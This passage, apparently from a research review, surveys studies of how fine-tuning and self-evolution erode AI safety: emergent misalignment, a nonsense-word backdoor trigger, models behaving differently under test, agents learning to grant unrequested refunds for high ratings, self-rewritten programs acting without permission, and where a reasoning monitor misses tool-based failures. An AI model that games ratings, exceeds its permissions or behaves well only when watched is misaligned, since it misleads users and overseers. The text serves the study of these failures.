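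Small models can also become misaligned when trained on different data. In a post of the same title, Turner's group describe narrowly harmful data sets that produced misaligned answers 40% of the time, with 99% of answers coherent. They saw the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. To find out what a questionable data set will do to a particular model, a developer still has to train the model and test it.

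### Harmless examples that weaken safety

Leaving harmful examples out of the training data isn't enough to keep a model safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, such as fraud and malware. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the answers with the worst rating.

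Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, with newer models and far less data. They first gave each model extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it produced no unsafe answers in their test, and then did the harmless fine-tuning. The table shows both sets of results, but the figures can be compared only within a year because the two groups used different judges.

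| Model and year of the experiment | Harmless training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, 2023 | Alpaca, one pass | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2026 | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | 0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2026 | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | 0% | 72.4% |

A person who read those 100 examples would have found nothing to object to. Choosing more carefully helps only somewhat. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data, Llama still gave unsafe answers to 54.2% of the requests, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples.

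The training in these experiments was fairly harsh. Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, and a developer would probably notice that and discard the model. A gentler method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, needs less computation and is more worrying because the harm is harder to notice. After training on 100 examples, Llama's knowledge score was slightly higher than before, but it gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 58.8%. A developer who tested only whether the model had become more useful would have missed the unsafe answers.

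Other harmless material has a similar effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school maths problems weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did, and a method designed to protect refusals during training preserved much of the safety. The tests by Guo and colleagues show that a model can become less safe even when its developer makes no obvious mistake in choosing the data. A system that trains itself on harmless tasks might become less safe in the same way. The tests covered only English and models with seven or eight billion weights, so they don't show how the largest models would respond.

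### Tracing the fault and retraining

Defenders of curated training can reasonably reply that people were able to discover all these failures because the training stayed fixed long enough to study. A fixed data set, which Betley's controls depended on, lets people read the examples, repeat the run with one thing changed, trace the fault and retrain the model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause. They first showed that the misalignment didn't depend on training with code. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wrong advice on health, law and other subjects also caused misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not.

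They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to something a person can recognise. The search went as follows:

1. Record how active each of 2.1 million features is on a set of test questions, before and after the bad training.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Strengthen each of these artificially in the original model and see whether it starts to misbehave.
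4. Weaken the most promising ones in the misaligned models and see whether the misbehaviour stops.

Ten features stood out. The strongest responded, in ordinary text, to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. They proposed that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its general training, and that training on insecure code, which a malicious character is more likely to write, strengthened that character along with everything else it might say. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a compatible pattern in several models. Features linked to manipulation and sarcasm rose while those linked to refusal and empathy fell, although most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

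Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, one for every 50 bad examples, reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

Refusals lost through harmless training were also easy to restore. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to return their models to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. The damaged network still contained the signal to refuse, but a signal to comply overtook it near the output. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe version into the damaged one restored 96.9% of refusal's earlier lead over compliance.

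Developers can also avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of models during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. After 8 of the 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task and was not measurably more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

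### Faults that remain after the repair

The repair by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looks complete on the questions they used to measure misalignment. To test whether the fault had really gone, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests. But they gave misaligned answers again when told to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

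Diluting the bad data had the same result. When requests looked like code, GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 trained on the same mix did so 31.2% of the time. Without that cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

The cue can be harmless. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also revised the result of one of the 2025 controls. A model trained on insecure code for educational purposes did become misaligned, but only when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

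These results qualify OpenAI's success but don't overturn it. Dubiński and colleagues used ordinary conversation for the repair, whereas OpenAI's most successful repair used secure code. OpenAI's researchers found that the model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice, so good examples from the affected field may remove more of the fault. They also say that some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original level after further training. A score of 0.1% on general questions can't show which faults remain in other contexts.

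Someone could also create such a fault on purpose. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three nonsense words followed them. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of requests in a normal safety test, and to 63.3% when the researchers added the three words. Some models behave differently when they detect signs that people are training or testing them, so a good test result may apply only to their behavior during tests.

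Measurements of a network's internal activity may reveal some of what tests miss. In OpenAI's experiments, a "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat at programming, which also scored zero on the main test. But the researchers already knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for, and they compared two versions separated by a short period of training. They don't claim that the method would find an unknown fault after a long period of training.

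Using such a feature to correct the model during training is less reliable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to penalise misaligned features, in which misalignment had developed through another route by the second pass through the data. The paper's stricter method, which blocks the relevant direction in the network altogether, still worked at that point.

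Even the choice of measure can change how safe a model appears. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a program that checked answers for harm with one that checked for refusals. The models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal. A developer who counted only refusals could therefore mistake a more helpful model for a more dangerous one.

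### How much control curated training secures

Prediction is the weakest of the three abilities. Developers can estimate how a frozen model will do on cases like those in their tests, but they couldn't infer from the training examples that training on insecure code would lead a model to praise Nazis, or that training on 100 ordinary instructions would undo a model's refusals. Researchers could often reproduce these effects after seeing them, though some models became misaligned in only one of two runs.

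Curated training gives people a better chance of detecting a fault, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The model stays the same while they test it, and they know what data it was trained on. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had put the poisonous fish recipes into the data. If the model had collected its own recipes, they would first have had to find the pattern in its records.

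Curated training does best at reversal, but retraining a model and restoring an old copy have different effects. Retraining works quickly but may leave a hidden fault behind. Restoring the copy from before the bad fine-tuning removes everything the fine-tuning added, including triggers nobody has found. However, the developer also loses any useful skills the model gained in the same run, and any faults already in the older copy remain.

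Developers who train a system on chosen scenarios can predict its behavior less well than it seems, so they give up less predictability than it might appear when they let the system modify itself. The larger loss would be the fixed data set, the frozen model and the copy saved just before the fault, which people relied on to find and repair the failures described here.

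## Whether safety training survives self-directed updates

When an AI system learns from its own tasks or experience, developers find out only afterwards whether it still refuses harmful requests and stays within its instructions. In most experiments so far, systems did so less reliably after this training. It is much less clear that choosing their own material caused the decline, since harmless training chosen by people can have a similar effect.

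Shao and colleagues ran the widest set of tests. They call self-evolution that causes unintended harm "misevolution", and they looked for it separately in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to complete a task).

### Training on self-made tasks

Absolute Zero trains a model on programming tasks that the model writes itself, and nothing in this training looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way, each with the model it had started from. They gave both versions harmful requests without using any tricks to get around refusals. The first three tests in the table measure how often the answers were safe, and the last measures how often the model refused to write malicious software.

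| Starting model | HarmBench, 400 requests | HEx-PHI, 300 requests | SALAD-Bench, about 21,000 requests | RedCode-Gen, 160 malware requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | No result |
| General, 14 billion weights | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | No result |
| Coding, 7 billion weights | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
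| Coding, 14 billion weights | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

A 4.5-point fall on 400 requests could be due to chance, but every model did worse on every test it took. The largest falls were in programming, which the models had practised. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 malware requests to refusing one.

The researchers repeated the self-training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually throughout the run. One training run can't show how such losses build up over many generations, but the gradual decline suggests that a developer who tested often could have noticed the trend and stopped early.

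Other kinds of self-training had similar results. AgentGen, in which a language model invents environments and planning tasks for an agent to train on, made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less safe. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, finds its own recent failures and sets itself harder tasks based on them. After self-training, its rate of completing unsafe actions across 140 test tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In tasks involving fraudulent websites, which the original agent usually avoided clicking on, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. In tasks involving reCAPTCHA, the check that websites use to tell people from programs, the rate fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each kind of task had only about 14 cases, so the overall rate is more reliable than the rate for any one kind.

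Shao and colleagues argue that self-evolution also takes away one of the developer's usual remedies. In ordinary fine-tuning, people can add safety examples to the data set before training begins, and Guo and colleagues found that even a few can restore lost refusals. A model that writes its own tasks during training has no finished data set to add them to. Removing harmful material wouldn't have been enough either, because the models became less safe even when their self-made data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

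This makes the data harder to control, but not impossible. A developer could still insert a safety task after every 20 that the model writes, or have a program reject certain kinds of task. But the developer would have to choose these rules without knowing what the model would write, and might have to change them as the model changed.

### Memories of successful work

An agent that learns through memory keeps the same weights, so the effects of safety training on the network remain, but its notes can still change how it behaves. Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, the coding agent that extracts strategies from its past attempts, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent went through three rounds of learning on 50 real software faults. The researchers then gave it its collected strategies and the 160 malware requests.

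The agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) without the notes and 87 (54.4%) with them. Successful attacks rose from one to 33. In the other 40 cases with the notes, the agent didn't refuse, but its code didn't count as a successful attack.

Both the notes and the instructions changed between these two tests. In the first, the instructions said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant. In the second, they also invited it to learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks". Some of the fall might therefore come from the longer prompt, or from instructions that made a malware request look like another engineering task.

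A later experiment dealt with the length of the prompt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless work, either using websites or doing household tasks in a simulated home. They then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured how often they carried them out. For five of the models, they also replaced the memories with extra detail in the general instructions, which made the prompt equally long. The web tests gave these results:

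| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, no memory | With memories of harmless work | With a longer prompt but no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore explains most of the change, with little due to length. GPT-4o also became less safe as it retrieved more memories at a time, though each was harmless.

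To find out why, Zhao and colleagues read cases in which adding memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Many of the memories described a general procedure, such as opening something and then putting an object inside. Others described an action that is harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. All of them recorded how to finish a job, and none showed a job the agent should have refused.

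Some of these changes had a less worrying explanation. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of them, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memories had taught the agent to format its commands properly. Without the memories, it had tried to carry out the harmful instruction but failed because it wrote the command badly. The agent looked safer without memories partly because it was less competent, and a test that counts only harmful outcomes doesn't distinguish a failed attempt from a refusal.

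Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. A company that gave an agent memory to get more work done might find that hard to accept.

### The refund that earned a high rating

The memories in those experiments weakened refusals. An agent can also learn a bad rule about how to succeed from its memories, as the customer-service agent did when it began to offer unrequested refunds. Shao and colleagues call this "deployment-time reward hacking" because it happens while people are using the agent.

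The first of two tests used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw memories of three past successes and three past failures before it received a new request. Seven leading models followed the pattern in the memories against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked well in the past.

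In another experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and was tested on 10 requests after every tenth conversation. It behaved safely through round 50, but its safety collapsed in the test at round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund some time after round 50 and received a high rating, and it then began to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked for. This was much more abrupt than the slow decline during Absolute Zero's training, and a developer who tested only every 50 rounds would have missed it until round 100.

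Another language model played the customers and gave the ratings, so the simulation doesn't show how often real customers would teach an agent this lesson. The paper's appendix includes instructions for a simulated customer who gives a high score only if a salesperson lies about a drone. Such feedback makes the agent very likely to learn a bad rule. But real feedback can also be wrong, and the email assistant that learns to treat silence as approval would have the same problem without anyone trying to mislead it.

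### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes a tool for one job may later use it in a job where it isn't safe. In each of 25 cases, Shao and colleagues first gave an agent a harmless task, such as extracting an archive, and let it save a tool for it. Then they gave the agent a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive containing a file path that leads outside the intended folder, so that extracting it could overwrite a system file.

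Agents running on eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of these second tasks. In slightly more than half of the failures, the tool had a weakness. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. One agent made a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. It left in ages and postcodes, which somebody might use to identify the patients.

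These failures are serious, but the result shows only how often the agents failed, not whether self-evolution made them fail more often. An agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes. A test with tools from the internet has the same limitation. Researchers hid malicious code in eight popular software projects and asked six models to package them for use. The best model refused only 7.28% of the 371 altered versions. The models were poor at noticing hidden code, but the test doesn't show that self-evolution had made them worse at it.

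In the workflow experiment, AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, spent 20 rounds improving how an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming problems. Afterward, the agent's refusal rate for malware requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its rate of successful attacks had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The new workflow, which looked harmless, asked the model for three separate answers and then had it combine them or choose the best. This last step tended to favour the most complete answer, so it tended to pass over refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow returns a refusal only when all three attempts refuse, the chance of a refusal is 0.363³, or about 4.8%. This is close to the measured refusal rate of 5.6%, though the match may be partly luck because three attempts at the same request aren't really independent. Still, the calculation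 shows how an agent can lose most of its refusals without any change to the underlying model.

### Pairs of agents in SEABench

An agent may act differently when given the same task twice, so a difference between tests before and after an update may be due to chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each self-evolving agent with a twin that couldn't modify itself, using the same tasks. The agents worked as personal assistants with 89 files of invented records covering one person's email, calendar, health, finances and more.

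SEABench contains 48 sequences of tasks. In each, an agent does five tasks it can learn from, then takes five safety tests with self-modification switched off. Within a sequence, the agent can change only one kind of component: its standing instructions, the way it handles memory, or its reusable tools and skills. None of the learning tasks includes an unsafe request, and the agent can complete every test without breaking a safety rule.

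There were 720 safety tests across the three models. The self-evolving agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins, so the learning was useful. But they broke a safety rule in 316 of the safety tests (43.9%), while the twins broke none.

The zero results from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They wrote 12 possible tests for each sequence and kept five that an unmodified agent had completed safely. A program then rewrote each of the five up to five times, looking for a version in which the self-evolving agent failed and its twin didn't. This is a reasonable way to find failures and trace their causes, but it can't show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

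Across every version of the tests that the search tried, the self-evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). This broader count reduces the gap from 44 percentage points to about 8. Only the self-evolving agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the twin failed in 242, so the self-evolving agents were sometimes safer than their twins.

Even the broader count isn't a fair sample, because the search was designed to find failures by self-evolving agents. Many of the 3,435 attempts were also rewordings of the same test, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated tests. The twins' lower completion rate also complicates the comparison, since an agent that makes no progress on a task has fewer opportunities to do harm. The broader count still supports the claim that self-modification made these agents less safe on balance, though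 by much less than the selected tests suggest.

Tools and skills had the highest failure rate in the selected tests, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details from a document only if its user asked. Agents that changed their instructions often added a rule containing "always", which took priority over a safety notice already in the file. Agents often kept a fact in memory but lost the information about where or when it applied.

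### Warnings, extra training and a reasoning monitor

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each of the four parts of an agent. They gave Absolute Zero's smaller general model a short period of safety training afterwards. They told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. They asked the models that packaged outside software to check whether the software was safe, and they added a safety reminder to the workflow step that combined the answers.

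| What changed | Measure | Before self-evolution | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: Absolute Zero, 7 billion | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: SE-Agent | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow: AFlow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Outside tools: Qwen3-235B | Malicious projects refused | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |

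No repair fully restored an agent to its original state. Extra training regained about 70% of what the model had lost, but memory and workflow recovered much less. The warning about outside software had the largest effect, though the model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. In the 40 cases with misleading memories, the instruction to treat memories as references reduced unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

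Das and colleagues tried reading the model's written reasoning before its answer could do harm. They first compared 480 reasoning records from Kimi K2.5, one of the three models. Self-evolving agents left unsupported claims uncorrected in 69.6% of their records, compared with 43.3% for their twins, and overrode a safety limit in 39.2%, compared with 20.8%. The researchers then built a two-stage monitor, in which small statistical models flag suspicious reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol checks whether the danger remains at the end.

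On 192 records that the monitor hadn't learned from, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 90.0% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions and 88.9% of those from changed memory, but only 54.8% of those from tools and skills, the component that caused the most failures. An agent's reasoning can be harmless when it decides to use a tool it made earlier and the fault is in the tool's code, so people would also need to inspect the tools or their output.

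The monitor also needs access to the model's full reasoning, so Das and colleagues couldn't use it on Grok 4.3, whose reasoning is available only in encrypted form. The monitor had learned from other records in SEABench, and it might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure.

### Programs that stayed safe

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results in a setting where researchers could state exactly what was allowed. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs to reduce the resources needed to run them. The programs had to check permission before acting, for example before writing to a file or using a tool.

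A rewrite can be safe when the agent makes it and unsafe later. Suppose the email assistant may pay invoices and asks the accounts system for permission each time. To save effort, it changes its code to remember the answer and ask again only when its own permission record changes. The new code passes every test. The company then introduces a rule that the assistant may pay invoices only while its manager has permission to pay them. If the manager loses that permission, the assistant's record doesn't change, so it keeps paying without asking again.

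The researchers introduced a change of this kind after four rounds of rewriting. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced, 22 then took actions they had no permission for, even though each had passed all the earlier tests. The original programs, which asked every time, still worked correctly. Programs rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by not doing work they had permission to do, while those rewritten by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

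Finding the fault didn't always stop a system from using the unsafe program. Some self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep an archive of earlier versions with their test scores. In 22 of 48 runs built from parts of such systems, the unsafe program stayed in use because its old score was still the best, although each of those archives also contained a correct program. When Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on the archived programs and updated the scores, all 48 runs used a correct program. On a separate set of tests with more complicated combinations of events, 43 of the 48 were fully correct and three were unsafe, compared with six fully correct and 25 unsafe when the old scores were used.

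An unsafe program could also survive because many systems keep their current program when every proposed replacement fails. In all 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements had failed, this rule left the unsafe program running, whereas going back to the original program restored safety.

The results also depended on which version of a program the language model tried to repair. Three models each spent six rounds repairing failed programs, 42 in total. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed version, compared with only one when they had started again from the original.

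In the main experiment, the researchers followed 288 matched runs for 12 rounds under each of several sets of rules. Under two of these sets, every program ended fully correct. One required running all the tests on every version from the start, and the other required returning to an earlier version that still passed whenever the current one failed. The finished programs cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests. A system that changes its programs often and uses each one only briefly could spend more on testing than it saves.

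This is good evidence that a system can modify itself usefully and stay safe. But the programs were small and started out correct, and the researchers could check automatically whether each action was allowed. The language models that rewrote the programs never changed, so the result shows that a permission rule in code survived, but not whether a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests would. No equally exact test exists for that tendency, so the method can't simply be applied to Absolute Zero or SE-Agent.

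### The missing comparison

The results from Absolute Zero are weaker evidence than they appear that safety training doesn't survive when a system directs its own learning, because some of the models had little safety training to lose. Those models began as base models, which have gone through general training but not the later stages that turn a model into a careful assistant. Even before self-training, the four models gave unsafe answers to between 29% and 36% of the HarmBench requests, so self-training wore away a fairly weak habit of refusing. This objection doesn't apply to SE-Agent, whose model had refused almost every malware request before it began to collect memories.

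More generally, a before-and-after test doesn't show how safe a model would have been if people had chosen its training material. Absolute Zero's models had more training than the models they started from, all of it about programming. A copy of a starting model trained for just as long on ordinary programming exercises might have become equally unsafe. This is quite plausible, since a hundred harmless instructions were enough to weaken refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

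The memory experiments give some reason to think that the content of a memory matters more than who chose it. In the 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, Shao and colleagues wrote the misleading memories themselves, and the models still followed them. Zhao and colleagues tested both a fixed memory, prepared in advance from a set collection of tasks, and one that the agent kept extending as it worked. In the web tests, GPT-4o carried out 50% of the harmful tasks with the fixed memory and 51% with the growing one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23% and 22%. The two kinds of memory used different software and settings, so the results aren't properly comparable, but they give no sign that continuing to add to their memories made the agents much less safe.

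None of these four studies trained the same model for the same length of time on self-chosen and human-chosen material. An experiment that did so could start with three copies of one model that has had thorough safety training:

1. Copy A trains on programming tasks that people chose.
2. Copy B writes its own programming tasks, as in Absolute Zero.
3. Copy C trains on the tasks that copy B wrote, in the same order, but has no influence on them.

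All three copies would need the same learning algorithm, the same number of training steps and about the same amount of text. The researchers would compare them at equal levels of programming skill, to avoid mistaking incompetence for safety, and would include harmless requests to see whether any copy refused too much. They would also have to repeat the experiment several times, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that the same training can make a model misaligned in one run and not in another.

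Suppose the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests. After training, copy A, which trained on tasks that people chose, refuses 85%. Copy B, which wrote its own tasks, refuses 75%, and copy C, which trained on copy B's tasks, refuses 76%. Copy A lost 10 points, so half of copy B's 20-point loss would probably have happened anyway. Copy C lost 9 points more than copy A because of the particular tasks that copy B wrote. Only the remaining point would come from the way copy B's tasks changed in response to its own learning.

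With those results, developers could treat self-training much like any other fine-tuning, adding safety examples and screening the tasks for whatever made copy C less safe than copy A. If copy C instead refused 85%, like copy A, while copy B still refused only 75%, screening individual tasks would probably not help much, because the same tasks would be no worse than human-chosen ones for a model that hadn't written them. Developers would then have to limit how far the model could steer its own training.

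## Whether errors grow from one round of self-training to the next

In the imagined experiment with three copies, the model that steered its own training lost a single point of refusals, which would hardly matter if it happened once. But Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a process of many rounds, each reusing what earlier rounds produced, so mistakes could build up from round to round just as gains might.

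A simple rule shows when they do:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b

Here e(t) is the error after round t, a is the share of that error that carries over to the next round, and b is the new error that each round adds. The error could be the percentage of harmful requests that a model wrongly answers. In the table, the initial error is 0 and b is 1.

| Share carried over | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 50 |
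|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| a = 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

When a is below 1, the error levels off at b/(1 − a), which is 2 for a = 0.5 and b = 1. When a is exactly 1, the error rises by b every round. When a is above 1, each round enlarges the error from the round before, so the total grows faster and faster.

Correction from outside lowers a. Suppose a would be 1.1, but before each round people remove a fifth of the inherited error by retraining the model on good examples. Then a falls to 0.88, and the error levels off at about 8.3. Fresh data from outside the system can also lower a, because they don't contain the old model's mistakes. Millidge's thermostat example, in which drift levelled off at three units, follows this rule with a and b both equal to 0.75.

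It is hard to tell from a short experiment whether a is above or below 1. After 10 rounds, the error is 9.6 if a is 0.99 and 10.5 if a is 1.01. After 1,000 rounds, it is 100 in the first case and about two million in the second. None of the language-model experiments below ran much beyond 20 rounds.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality in a series of models that learn from one another's output. In the standard illustration, each model is a normal distribution (a bell curve) rather than a neural network. A statistician fits the first curve to the heights of 100 people by calculating their mean and variance, which measures how widely the heights spread. The statistician then draws 100 invented heights from that curve, discards the real ones, and fits a new curve to the invented heights.

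The points in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the usual formula underestimates the variance by 1% on average when there are 100 points. Each round repeats this underestimate on what the last round left:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average. A typical run keeps only about 13%, with almost no very tall or very short people left.

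Now suppose that each round adds 100 invented heights to the real ones and all the earlier invented ones, then fits the curve to the whole collection. The expected loss of variance is still 1% in the first round, but only 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. In round k it is 1/k² of a percent. These losses add up to less than 1.7%, so the expected variance stays above 98% of its original value however many rounds there are.

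*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. If the first model's error is c, replacing the data each round gives an error of 100c after 100 rounds, while keeping all the data never gives more than about 1.65c. In both cases the old error carries over in full, so a is 1. Keeping the data helps because each new batch is a smaller share of the total, which makes b shrink from round to round.

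Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). As Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe those experiments, each new model, including the language models, learned from a fixed amount of data that always came from the previous model. They objected that in practice old texts stay available and training sets grow. To test this, they trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. In each round they trained a new model from scratch, with these results for a model with nine million weights:

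| Training data for each new model | Loss in round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's stories | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Only the latest model's stories, but more of them each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | No result |
| The original stories and all the generated ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | No result |

A loss of 1.82 means that the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 16%, and a loss of 2.91 means about 5%. By the eighth round of replacement, a larger model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". The second row shows that more synthetic text slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

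Keeping the data didn't always stop errors from growing. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of models to generate faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rare. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on a growing amount of synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data, even if it doesn't collapse.

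Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and as generally irreversible. The irreversibility applies to the collapsed model, since a developer who saved the original data could train a new one. Xie and Hu also list warning signs developers can monitor, such as less varied output and worse answers on rare subjects.

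Rare cases matter for safety too. Suppose asking a person is the right action for one email in 100, and an email assistant trains each round on 100 of its own past decisions. Even if it always decides correctly, there is a 37% chance that none of those decisions was to ask a person. The next version would have no examples of asking to learn from. An assistant could lose a cautious habit this way even if nothing had changed its goal.

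### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can also pass on a trait that its successor didn't have before. Cloud and colleagues discovered a surprising form of this and described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a particular animal, such as owls.
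2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without telling it about owls.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, though it was trained only on numbers. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, an open model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training and 50.4% afterwards. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

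A theorem helps explain why the subject of the data matters so little. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will move far enough for a trait to be noticeable.

In many conditions the trait did not transfer. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer it between different base models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer across models, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which a trait did transfer when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1. In the models that did show the effect, it appeared with LoRA but disappeared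 when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the default instructions that come before a conversation, and the rate for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed these. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), plain gradient descent doesn't pass on the trait, while more elaborate training methods do.

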